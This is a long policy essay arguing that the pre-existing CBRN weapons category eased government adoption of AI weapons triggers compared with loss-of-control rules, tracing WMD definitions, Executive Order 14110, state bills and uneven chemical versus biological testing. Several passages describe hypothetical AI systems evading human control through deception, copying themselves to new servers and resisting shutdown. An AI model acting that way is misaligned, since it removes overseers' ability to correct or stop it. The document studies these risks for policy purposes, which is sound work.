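# How the CBRN Security Category Eased Government Adoption of AI Weapons Triggers

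## The claim and the terms it needs

Governments found it easier to make rules about AI and weapons of mass destruction than rules about losing control of AI, because they already had a security category for the weapons. That category, CBRN, groups four quite different kinds of weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Long before anyone worried about advanced AI, governments ran offices to detect these weapons, kept information about how to make them secret, listed the materials and equipment that could not be taken across a border without permission, and practised coordinating several departments' response to a single threat.

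In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, officials began to ask whether a general-purpose AI model could help a person without scientific training build a CBRN weapon. They also heard warnings that people might one day be unable to direct or stop AI systems. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on AI safety, included both concerns in a single definition.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS that covers the period up to June 2026, compares six state bills on the most powerful AI models. All six cover CBRN weapons, but none covered loss of control until California's S.B. 53 in 2025. Bills in Massachusetts, Illinois and New York then included it too.

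### Five terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as Mythos, which the AI company Anthropic put on restricted release in April 2026. This definition is awkward for lawyers because it changes as the technology advances. The 2023 order used a more fixed term, the dual-use foundation model, which means a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), learned from broad data, and works in many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order's three examples are lowering the barrier to CBRN weapons for non-experts, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that meets the definition still does so after safeguards are added.

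Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. If 10 in 100 novices can complete a laboratory task with an internet connection, and 25 in 100 can when they also have the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Researchers studying uplift for weapons can rarely use the real task, because the work might break national security law or a treaty such as the Biological Weapons Convention. They substitute something harmless, such as growing low-risk bacteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes mixed results. Earlier studies found little or no effect, while a newer study found that models without safeguards helped substantially with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon.

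The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of task. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns against comparing a new model only with models already on the market. Each release may then appear to add little risk while the total keeps rising.

A weapons trigger turns a measurement of this kind into a duty. If a model can help with CBRN weapons to a stated degree, its developer must report the fact, test further, add safeguards or stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces one developer's threshold, which a model crosses when its instruction would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". Evidence that a model has crossed a threshold is seldom as clear as the threshold's wording. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its tests had not definitively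 shown that the model had reached the company's CBRN thresholds. The company applied its stricter safeguards anyway, because it could not rule out that further testing would show this. In Raman and colleagues' statistical terms, a rule can impose the duty when the average estimate of uplift passes the threshold, or as soon as the upper end of the confidence interval does. Small studies have wide intervals, so under the second, stricter rule, uncertainty alone is often enough to trigger the duty.

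An institutional home is an office with a mandate, staff, expertise and tools for a given risk. In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office was such a home for CBRN threats. In Nover's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, the office's head, Mary Ellen Callahan, said it held the department's CBRN expertise and supplied training, equipment and detection technology.

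Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a system might keep copying itself to new servers while its developer tries to shut it down. Official definitions disagree about how final the loss has to be. In the *International AI Safety Report*, control is lost when there is "no clear path to regaining" it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording leaves open whether they might regain it.

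Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and found no agreed meaning of "loss of control". Their paper, *The Loss of Control Playbook*, proposes three degrees. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control covers severe damage that they can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and may include human extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) divides the causes into systems that work to undermine human control and accidents, in which people come to depend on AI too heavily or many systems interact faster than anyone can follow. An official asked to prepare for "loss of control" would first have to find out which of these events was meant.

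### How far a government has gone

Uptake, meaning how far a government has gone with a risk, has five steps:

1. Naming: an official document lists the risk.
2. Assigning: an office receives the job of dealing with it.
3. Testing: officials, or people working for them, check whether models have the dangerous ability.
4. Binding: the law obliges developers to assess the risk, reduce it or report on it.
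5. Halting: the government can stop the training, release or use of a model until the risk comes down.

A government does not have to take these steps in order. For example, a legislature can require developers to manage a risk before any government office knows how to test for it.

Most government action so far falls on the first four steps, so a "trigger" usually means a document, a test or a safeguard, and seldom a halt. California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS found no such "kill switch" requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

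The clearest American case of something like a halt came in June 2026, when a federal export-control directive barred people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. War on the Rocks reported that Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. The alarm over Mythos concerned hacking, not CBRN weapons. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described the Trump administration's practice as effectively approval before release, though the bills that would write into law a power to block models had not passed.

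### The argument

In its simplest form the argument runs as follows.

1. Governments already had offices, secrets, control lists and working routines for CBRN threats.
2. Officials could describe AI help with such weapons as a case of that threat, without new concepts.
3. This lowered the cost of acting.
4. Loss of control had no such inheritance.

Therefore governments adopted weapons triggers earlier, and took them further, than measures against loss of control.

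The description in premise 2 was easy to produce because nearly everything in it was already familiar, including the weapon and the terrorist. The model fills the role once given to a textbook or a renegade scientist. Callahan described AI in these terms, as something that lowers "barriers to entry" for hostile actors. The office's answer was "pathway defeat", or stopping an adversary at one of the many stages between an idea and a working weapon. Specialists in CBRN defence have since continued to use their field's existing terms. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) drew a research agenda from five workshops with experts in AI safety and CBRN deterrence. The agenda's themes are deterrence, arms races and the balance between offence and defence.

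Callahan told Nover that the office was not asking for new powers "in the first instance". Export controls, rules on technology transfer and criminal law already gave it ways to act. Officials who can act under existing law do not have to wait for a vote in Congress, which makes adoption much easier.

Loss of control had no such settled meaning. Stix and colleagues looked in older safety-critical fields for a definition they could use for AI, but found none. The term's meaning varied by field. It can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path in aviation, unauthorised access to personal data in cybersecurity, or a missing radioactive source in the nuclear field.

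Government did have some relevant methods, though. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) treated loss of control as one of three national-security scenarios and drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing their nature or timing. But these methods did not come with an office responsible for loss of control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) still treated as open whether existing frameworks could adequately detect a loss of control and respond to it.

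The conclusion also fits some steps of uptake better than others. The 2023 order named both risks in the same sentence, so neither began with a lead in naming. The order then gave CBRN threats their own section, with a department in charge and a deadline, but did not do the same for the evasion of human control. In state law, the lead for CBRN is smaller than the history of the bills suggests. S.B. 1047, which covered CBRN weapons but not loss of control, never took effect. S.B. 53, the first of the six bills that a governor signed, covered both risks. If the inheritance mattered, its effect should be clearest in assigning and testing, where existing staff and expertise matter most.

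### What the claim explains

The claim is about why governments acted as they did. Neither it nor the order in which they took up the two risks shows that CBRN weapons are the greater danger.

Callahan, for example, who headed the responsible office, felt "more sanguine" about AI after studying the matter for the president, because physically making such weapons remains hard. The office worked on the problem because that was its job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to biological and chemical risk, given how difficult it is to obtain materials and carry out the procedures.

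Some critics think the emphasis on CBRN has done harm. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that a policy focus on models that might help design CBRN weapons has led governments to overlook another military danger, the use of commercial models and the personal data inside them for surveillance and targeting. Raman and colleagues worry that narrow thresholds for advanced misuse draw attention away from the harms of present systems. Neither objection counts against the causal claim, because if an inherited category steers attention, we would expect governments to neglect whatever falls outside it.

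Slow uptake does not show that loss of control is remote either, but it leaves room for a rival explanation. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* stated that AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, although they were improving in relevant areas. Governments may therefore have acted first on CBRN because the evidence for it came first, and the old offices may have mattered little. CBRN would come first under either explanation, so the dates alone cannot decide between them. Comparisons with other threats are more informative. Cyberattack, for example, was also familiar to governments before frontier models, and it too appears in every state bill that CSIS tracked.

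The CBRN category may have eased adoption even if it was not the only or largest cause. The claim is false if governments would have adopted weapons triggers just as soon and to the same extent without the category.

### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

CSIS and Raman and colleagues supply most of the dates up to June 2026.

- **30 October 2023:** President Biden issues Executive Order 14110.
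- **November 2023:** Governments issue the Bletchley Declaration at the UK AI Safety Summit.
- **April 2024:** The Department of Homeland Security delivers its report on AI and CBRN threats to the White House; Axios covered its public release in June.
- **May 2024:** At a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promise to define thresholds for intolerable risk.
- **June 2024:** The European Union enacts its AI Act.
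- **September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes California's S.B. 1047.
- **October 2024:** President Biden issues a national security memorandum on AI.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- **July 2025:** The Trump administration releases America's AI Action Plan.
- **September 2025:** Governor Newsom signs S.B. 53.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
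- **April 2026:** Anthropic puts Mythos on restricted release.
- **June 2026:** The White House sets up voluntary government access to models before release, and the export-control directive on Mythos and Fable follows on 12 June.
- **2 August 2026:** The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act are due to begin, on the schedule that BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave in February.
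- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign a voluntary White House accord, which Hiscott and Hendrycks describe in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026).
- **4 October 2026:** President Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).
- **19 November 2026:** The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs publishes the outline of a bipartisan AI safety bill.
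- **4 December 2026:** Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier AI bills in Congress and report a White House deadline of 31 December for developers to hire outside safety auditors.

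## How CBRN became one category, and what it leaves out

The category that officials applied to AI in 2023 took shape in the three years after Hiroshima, and diplomats first used it to divide work between two committees. The Archbishop of Canterbury had already used the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" in a Christmas message in 1937, when the new weapon people feared was the bomber. *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction" (Revised)* (Carus, 2012) traces the phrase through disarmament talks, military doctrine and American politics. It focuses largely on which weapons officials listed under the phrase and their practical reasons for lengthening or shortening those lists.

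### From the atomic bomb to a list of four

On 15 November 1945 President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for removing atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction" from national arsenals. They had met because of atomic weapons. Carus traces the addition of other weapons to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had run American military research during the war. Bush wanted any system of international control to cover biological weapons too. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly repeated the phrase in its first resolution, which set up a commission on atomic energy.

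In 1948 a second UN body, the Commission for Conventional Armaments, defined the weapons it would not deal with. These weapons of mass destruction (WMD) were atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to these. The definition included all four members of CBRN decades before the abbreviation became common. *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011), which recommends dropping the term WMD, explains that the commission wanted to restrict the scope of its own mandate.

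The General Assembly formally accepted the definition in 1977. In 1975, the Soviet Union had proposed a treaty against new types of WMD in general, while Western governments preferred to negotiate about particular weapons as they appeared. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has had new types of WMD on its agenda for decades and has never agreed on one. The definition still includes the clause on future weapons, but the clause has had very little effect.

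Until around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, politicians who spoke of weapons of mass destruction almost always meant nuclear weapons. The term then spread quickly. President Clinton's National Security Strategy of 1998 used "WMD" 31 times. Definitions multiplied as well: Carus identified more than 40 with some official or semi-official standing. They fall into six families:

1. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.
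2. CBRN weapons, which adds radiological weapons, meaning those that spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.
3. CBRN weapons and high explosives.
4. CBRN weapons, but only those capable of causing mass destruction or mass casualties.
5. Any weapons capable of causing mass destruction or mass casualties, whether or not they are CBRN.
6. Weapons of mass destruction "or effect", which can include all of the above and other means of massive disruption, such as cyberattacks.

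Some of these families of definitions classify weapons by kind, others by the amount of harm, and the fourth definition requires a weapon to qualify on both counts. Under the second definition, an envelope of anthrax spores that kills one person is a WMD, but a firebombing raid that kills 100,000 people is not. The raid would be a WMD under the fifth.

### A definition decides who does the work

The vagueness of the term "WMD" became a practical problem when the Pentagon had to put someone in charge of combating them. In January 2005, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld made US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, the lead command for "combating WMD". The Pentagon's official definition of WMD at the time included high explosives, which almost every American combat unit either carries or expects to face. Read literally, Rumsfeld's memorandum seemed to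 give one command authority over nearly all US forces. Carus describes this as a definitional problem with "clear bureaucratic implications".

In 2009, the Pentagon removed high explosives from its definition of WMD and kept CBRN weapons "capable of a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties". *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem* (Franklin, 2019) still quoted this wording as the official one. The definition also excludes the means of transporting or propelling a weapon if it can be separated from the weapon, so a missile that carries a nuclear warhead is not itself a WMD.

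Other parts of the government kept broader definitions. Enemark recounts that a court convicted Timothy McVeigh over the Oklahoma City truck bomb under the broader definition in American criminal law. Prosecutors have since brought WMD charges over pipe bombs, which the Pentagon treats as ordinary explosives. The definitions differ because prosecutors want a charge that fits many kinds of attack, while a military command wants a mission limited enough to complete.

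Officials apply the same reasoning to a new danger. They first ask whether it falls under a definition that someone already works with, because that person then has to deal with it. If the Pentagon had settled on the sixth family in 2009, hacking and anthrax would have been under one heading, and the same office might later have handled both AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI-assisted weapons. It settled on CBRN instead, so other officials remained responsible for cyberattacks.

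### Where a weapon-advising model fits

Suppose a general-purpose AI model tells a novice why an attempt to produce a nerve agent failed and how to fix it. The 1948 definition could cover this in two ways. The model could count as a new weapon of mass destruction under the clause on future weapons, or its answer could count as assistance with a chemical weapon, which the definition already lists.

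Under the clause on future weapons, the new thing must be a weapon and must have a destructive effect comparable to that of an atomic bomb or another listed weapon. The model in the example meets neither condition. Its advice does not itself injure anyone, and the nerve agent causes any destruction that follows. If a missile does not count as part of the warhead it delivers, there is even less reason to count a model that answered a question months earlier as part of a weapon.

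A model that helped a thousand people to make biological weapons could do more harm than one bomb. But if "comparable in destructive effect" covered such indirect effects, textbooks, university courses and laboratory suppliers would also count as weapons of mass destruction, since they too help many people at once. This reading would also need international agreement on a new type of weapon, which the Conference on Disarmament has never reached for any candidate.

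Treating an AI system as a source of assistance is much easier than deciding whether it is a weapon. A chemist who corrects a terrorist's recipe, for example, is an accomplice. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its member states to help anyone "in any way" with the activities it prohibits, and the Biological Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also have provisions against assistance. These treaties bind states, not AI companies, but they show that officials had long regarded help with a forbidden weapon as a separate problem from possession or use.

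AI developers wrote their own triggers in the same terms, treating AI as a new source of help with existing kinds of weapons. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's stricter safeguards of 2025 were meant for a system that could "substantially increase" the ability of people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses one of Meta's coding models, describes two Meta thresholds. The lower one covers the spread of medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill, and the higher one covers the spread of high-impact biological weapons to people of high skill.

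This leaves officials only one new question to answer, which is how much help the model gives. People who already study weapon makers can start work on it.

This reading also covers weapons that nobody has made before. A novel pathogen used to kill people is still a biological weapon, and Anthropic has a separate threat model for the production of novel chemical and biological weapons. The category can include new weapons without any change to its wording, but the official lists of particular substances within it must be amended to add them.

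This reading covers only harm that involves a listed weapon. It leaves out a system that copies itself to new servers and resists shutdown, because those actions don't give anyone a weapon such as a nerve agent. To bring such a system under the 1948 definition, a government would have to rely on the clause about future weapons and argue that something nobody aims or fires is a weapon. The 2023 executive order avoided this problem by naming the evasion of human control separately, but none of the work done on CBRN weapons since 1945 carried over to it.

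### Four weapons with little in common

Enemark would see how easily this happened as a warning. In *Farewell to WMD* he argues that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons differ so much in how people make them, what they do and how a state can respond that a shared name misleads policymakers. He is criticizing the term WMD in the first of the six senses, but adding radiological weapons would make the group even more varied.

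His best evidence is the record of use. Of the soldiers gassed on the Western Front in the First World War, 2 to 3 per cent died. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 13 people when it released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Conventional firebombing had killed an estimated 100,000 people in the same city in one night in 1945. The deadliest counterexample is the 1988 Iraqi attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, which killed up to 5,000 people, but the attackers also used conventional munitions there.

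Biological weapons are harder to classify because their effects vary widely. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. When members of a cult put salmonella on salad bars in Oregon in 1984, 751 people fell ill and none died. Yet the World Health Organization estimated in 1970 that 50 kilograms of anthrax, released from an aircraft over a city of five million, could kill 100,000 people if they went untreated. Enemark concludes that a biological weapon might cause mass destruction, while a nuclear weapon is certain to.

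People who defend the shared label often cite 1993 estimates from the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised the US Congress. The estimates were for hypothetical attacks on an unprotected city the size of Washington.

| Attack | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| 300 kg of sarin, by missile | 60–200 |
| 1,000 kg of sarin, from an aircraft | 300–8,000 |
| Hiroshima-size atomic bomb | 23,000–80,000 |
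| 30 kg of anthrax spores, by missile | 30,000–100,000 |
| One-megaton hydrogen bomb | 570,000–1.9 million |
| 100 kg of anthrax spores, from an aircraft | 130,000–3 million |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 50,000, which is awkward for a single category. Enemark also complains that officials and academics who quote the table leave out the agency's warning that the figures rested on "somewhat arbitrary assumptions". There were, and still are, no data on a large anthrax attack.

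Defences against these weapons also differ. A government can issue masks against a chemical attack and evacuate people as the cloud spreads. After a biological attack, doctors can treat many infections and contain an outbreak. Nothing comparable works against a nuclear blast. An official who thinks of all three as "the WMD threat" may therefore prepare for the wrong one.

The best reply is that this argument applies to descriptions, and CBRN is mainly a list. The words "mass destruction" imply that the weapons have a common effect, which Enemark shows they do not. An office can handle all four types in the CBRN list because the work overlaps, for example in detecting contamination or training emergency crews, without anyone in it believing that sarin is as destructive as a hydrogen bomb. Governments have also continued to treat the weapons differently where they needed to, with separate treaties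 for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The reply works less well for a weapons trigger that applies one threshold to all four kinds of weapon. "Uplift for CBRN weapons" could mean help with a poison that might kill a roomful of people or with a pathogen that might start a pandemic, and it seems strange to impose the same duty in both cases. Meta's two thresholds partly address this by separating medium from high impact and reserving the higher one for biological weapons. Enemark would presumably approve of the separation, though it is hard to see what purpose the common label still serves there.

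The claim that the CBRN category eased government adoption of AI weapons triggers does not depend on the category being scientifically unified, because a category can have a budget even if it is analytically weak. A forecast on the site of NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, may well be right that the value of WMD as an analytic category will be "increasingly open to question" by 2030.

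### Biology under the microscope, chemistry on a quiz

If the four types of weapon differ as much as Enemark thinks, we learn little about the others by testing for one. AI developers nevertheless test mainly for biological weapons, even when the test has a broader label.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a broader assessment for biological weapons than for chemical ones. To assess whether the model, Beam, could contribute to biological weapons, its developers examined what it knew, what it could do as an agent and what it refused. They also ran a trial with human participants and drew on an outside evaluation. They concluded that Beam offered no gain over a comparable model that anyone can download. For chemical weapons, they gave the model a multiple-choice test. They noted that a high score does not by itself demonstrate an operational ability to make such weapons. A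 low score would presumably not rule out that ability either.

Other developers also group these weapons under one heading but focus on biology. Meta's report on its coding model has a section on chemical and biological risks, which Meta assessed "with a focus on risks related to biological agents". Meta concluded that releasing the model openly was unlikely to add to the risk under either of its thresholds, one of which includes chemical weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 has a section on all four types of CBRN weapon, but its threat models focus on biology. The tests include virology tasks, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon.

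The pattern continued in 2026. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's higher threshold, which a model meets if it can replace or greatly accelerate the rare experts needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. The newest automated test for this threshold that MCNAIR knew of was an RNA sequence design task.

*Mind the Chemical Gap*, an essay in a newsletter on open-source intelligence and CBRN threats, calls this "the proxy habit". It gives the example of OpenAI, which has one combined category for biological and chemical capability and uses biological tests to indicate when a model has reached the thresholds. This works as long as the two abilities rise together. But the ingredients, production methods and supply chains are different, so a model could improve at chemistry without its biology scores moving, and nobody would notice.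 The essay also objects, from the defender's side, that existing chemical tests measure what a model knows or refuses, and none measures whether it could help an analyst find a hidden weapons programme in customs records or satellite images.

The essay's strongest argument relies on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. It presents a report by the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board as the first treaty-level acknowledgement that grouping the two weapons together has drawbacks. The attribution is shaky because the essay's source for the specific charge that chemical risks are undertested is an "independent commentary on the report" dated November 2025, four months before the report came out.

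The report itself, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes a smaller point about testing. Its working group of 15 experts considered a proposal for "red-flag" tests of biological design tools, which developers would run before release to find models that could significantly assist with high-consequence misuse. The group thought something similar might suit companies that sell AI tools for chemistry. This fits the view that biology is ahead, but the group was only suggesting that a method be borrowed, and the suggestion is addressed mostly to companies that don't develop frontier models.

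That difference deserves more attention than the essay gives it. Much of the OPCW report concerns specialised software, such as programs that start from a target molecule and work backwards to the steps for making it. Making a chemical warfare agent used to require long experience of troubleshooting and scaling up, along with materials and equipment that are hard to get. The working group found that planning software can now do some of the expert's work. The report also describes an experiment in which researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules predicted to be very toxic, some of them related to known warfare agents. A trigger that applies only to general-purpose models would miss such a tool, however good the trigger's chemistry test was.

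The OPCW cannot fill the gap by itself because, according to the report, it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The working group recommends that OPCW staff keep a list of companies offering AI tools for chemical synthesis, paying special attention to those that do not check who their users are. It also recommends that the staff draw up a list of signs of misuse that national authorities could look for.

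Developers have a reason for putting biology first. In a post addressed to sceptics, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team places AI-assisted biological attacks among dangers of low probability and high impact. A contagious pathogen can spread far beyond the people first exposed to it, which no chemical can do. *Mind the Chemical Gap* accepts that this made biology a defensible starting point. Enemark's figures also support the choice, since they suggest that an attacker needs far more of a chemical agent than a biological one to kill the same number of people. However, biological risk is not as well measured as the contrast with chemical risk implies. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's.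 Models soon reach the top scores on these sets, and it is uncertain what that implies for real attacks.

All this justifies spending more effort on biology, but not drawing conclusions about chemistry from a biological test. A developer that includes chemical weapons in a threshold has promised to find out whether a model crosses it, and chemistry can be tested separately. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) set a threshold for chemistry alone. Its tests did little to draw out the models' full abilities, yet the models still came close to the threshold, and the report concluded that safeguards specific to chemistry might be warranted. It also noted, as a reason for caution, that GPT-4 had answered 60 to 75 per cent of the questions correctly on a well-known test of weapons-related knowledge, while several studies found that models of that period gave people no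 significant advantage over the internet alone. The best available evidence on chemistry is therefore of a kind that biologists have already learned to distrust.

The category does not fully explain this imbalance. Chemical and biological weapons have both belonged to it since 1948, so if membership were enough to produce careful testing, chemical weapons would have had their share. International institutions do not explain the difference either, because chemical weapons have an organisation with inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention has no such body. Fear of a pandemic most likely decided which of the four types of weapon got the expensive tests. The category may have determined who would worry about AI and weapons, but not which weapon they would worry about.

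### The military uses outside the list

In *Mind the Gap*, Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker focus less on how well developers test for CBRN weapons than on the military uses of AI that the discussion leaves out, which they group under the military abbreviation ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance). They consider AI-assisted CBRN attacks hypothetical and ISTAR the military use with the most deployments, and they think policymakers should prioritize ISTAR over CBRN rather than the reverse.

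Their argument is mainly about personal data. Companies train general-purpose models on information about civilians, which they collect from the internet or buy from data brokers. The same information can help identify a person and put them on a target list. Governments treat data about nuclear or biological weapons as something that must not spread, but they allow personal data in models that anyone can use, including hostile states. Keeping a model's weights (its learned parameters) secret does not fully protect this data, because an attacker can extract some of it just by questioning the model. The authors want developers to remove personal data from training, and they suggest that armed forces may have to keep their systems separate from commercial models.

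The authors argue that the CBRN focus did harm by taking up attention and by shaping rules that could not cover the other danger. For example, the reporting duty in the 2023 executive order depended on the amount of computing used in training, which they believe effectively exempted the models that armed forces were then using. One weakness of their argument is that their most serious examples, the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy systems used in Gaza, are not general-purpose models. They acknowledge that these are a precedent for the danger rather than an instance of it. For commercial models, they had to rely in 2024 on what companies were offering, such as Primer Technologies' advertisement for software that writes targeting reports from public sources.

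A case much closer to what they had feared came in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* described it in November. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within a day. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir denies there is any evidence of a fault in its software. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

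Maven reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in this one. The cause of the deaths remains in dispute, and an outdated map can lead to a missile strike on a school even when no AI is involved. But if the reports about Claude are correct, a commercial model was used in a targeting system, and no CBRN trigger applied to that use.

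There are two good reasons to doubt that the CBRN focus caused the omission of military AI. First, governments did discuss military AI during these years, but in other meetings. The OPCW report mentions one series, on responsible AI in the military domain, which began with a summit in the Netherlands in 2023, the same year as the first AI Safety Summit in Britain. Second, the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and a focus on CBRN weapons can hardly explain that, since most of the Act concerns matters such as product safety and fundamental rights. Governments have an obvious motive to exempt their own armed forces from rules they write for private companies, whatever other dangers they have in mind.

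The critique still has some force. The 2023 summit on military AI produced a non-binding call to action, while concern about CBRN weapons led to tests and legal duties for developers. A government that wanted to look serious about AI and national security could point to those duties, which did not restrict its own military.

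## The offices and joint routines that received the AI work

Those tests and duties began as assignments to particular departments. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, lists three dangers together in its definition of a dual-use foundation model: help with CBRN weapons, powerful automated cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. After the definition, the order assigns AI tasks to officials, sets deadlines and specifies whom they must consult. Consultation takes up much of the text because no department had all the expertise the work required. Officials use the term "interagency process" for this routine, in which several departments share, review and report on one security problem.

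The routine works only if a department takes the lead. Biden's order provided a lead department for CBRN weapons and for cyberattacks, but not for the evasion of human control.

### What the order assigned

The CBRN tasks have their own section, 4.4, in which the Biden administration gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats, and how AI might help to counter them. The secretary had to consult the Energy Department, the White House science office, AI companies, academics and outside evaluators, then send the president a report identifying the types of model that might pose CBRN risks and recommending ways to regulate or oversee them. The Pentagon had 120 days to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Among other things, the study had to consider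 how training models on the government's own pathogen data could affect national security. The rest of the section covers how to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

The order also mentions CBRN weapons in sections on other subjects. Section 4.1 gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan tools for evaluating AI models. The tools had to cover at least nuclear, biological and chemical threats and threats to infrastructure and energy supply. The same paragraph twice directs the department to use "existing solutions", which implies that it already had some. Section 4.7 required a council of the government's chief data officers to write guidelines for security reviews of federal data, in case releasing the data helped someone develop CBRN weapons or autonomous cyberattacks. Every agency then had to review its own data, and for that step the order mentions only CBRN weapons.

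Section 4.3 covers cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, and sets about as many deadlines as the CBRN section. Agencies that regulate critical infrastructure had 90 days to work with Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to assess how AI might make that infrastructure easier to attack or more likely to fail. The Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for financial institutions. Homeland Security had 180 days to write safety guidelines for infrastructure owners, and the White House then had another 240 days to coordinate steps towards making them mandatory. That goes further than the CBRN section's request for recommendations, although the rules would have bound owners of infrastructure such as power stations, not AI developers.

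Cyberattacks therefore received at least as much official attention as CBRN weapons, and an existing agency was ready to handle them too. This slightly weakens the claim that the CBRN category eased government adoption, because it suggests that any danger with an established office would have eased it just as much.

The order has nothing comparable for the evasion of human control. The remaining subsections of Section 4, which covers safety and security, address other subjects. Section 4.5 deals with AI-generated images, video and text. Section 4.6 directs the Commerce Department to consult the public about models whose weights anyone can download, citing the risk that people will retrain these models or remove their safeguards. Section 4.8 calls for a national security memorandum on the government's military and intelligence use of AI and on adversaries' use of it.

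The closest thing to an assignment is one item in a reporting duty. Within 90 days, Commerce had to require developers of models above a certain size to report on their training, their security and the results of their safety tests. NIST, the government's standards agency and a part of Commerce, was to write guidance on such tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on four subjects:

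- help with biological weapons for people outside governments
- the discovery and exploitation of software flaws
- a model's ability to affect events, online or in the physical world, by means of software and other tools
- self-replication, or whether a model could copy or spread itself

The last item, self-replication, is a loss-of-control risk. But companies had to report only the tests they had chosen to run, so a company that had never looked into self-replication had nothing to report on it. Section 4 also does not assign any official to study the results that came in on that subject. By contrast, results on biological weapons would have reached a government in which Homeland Security was already preparing an assessment for the president.

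For evasion of control, the order completed the first of the five steps of uptake by naming the problem, and a small part of the fourth by requiring developers to report one symptom. It left out the second and third steps, in which an office takes on the problem and tests for it. The text contains no explanation. The drafters may have had no office to send the problem to, or they may have thought it too distant in 2023 to need one.

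### The report from the WMD office

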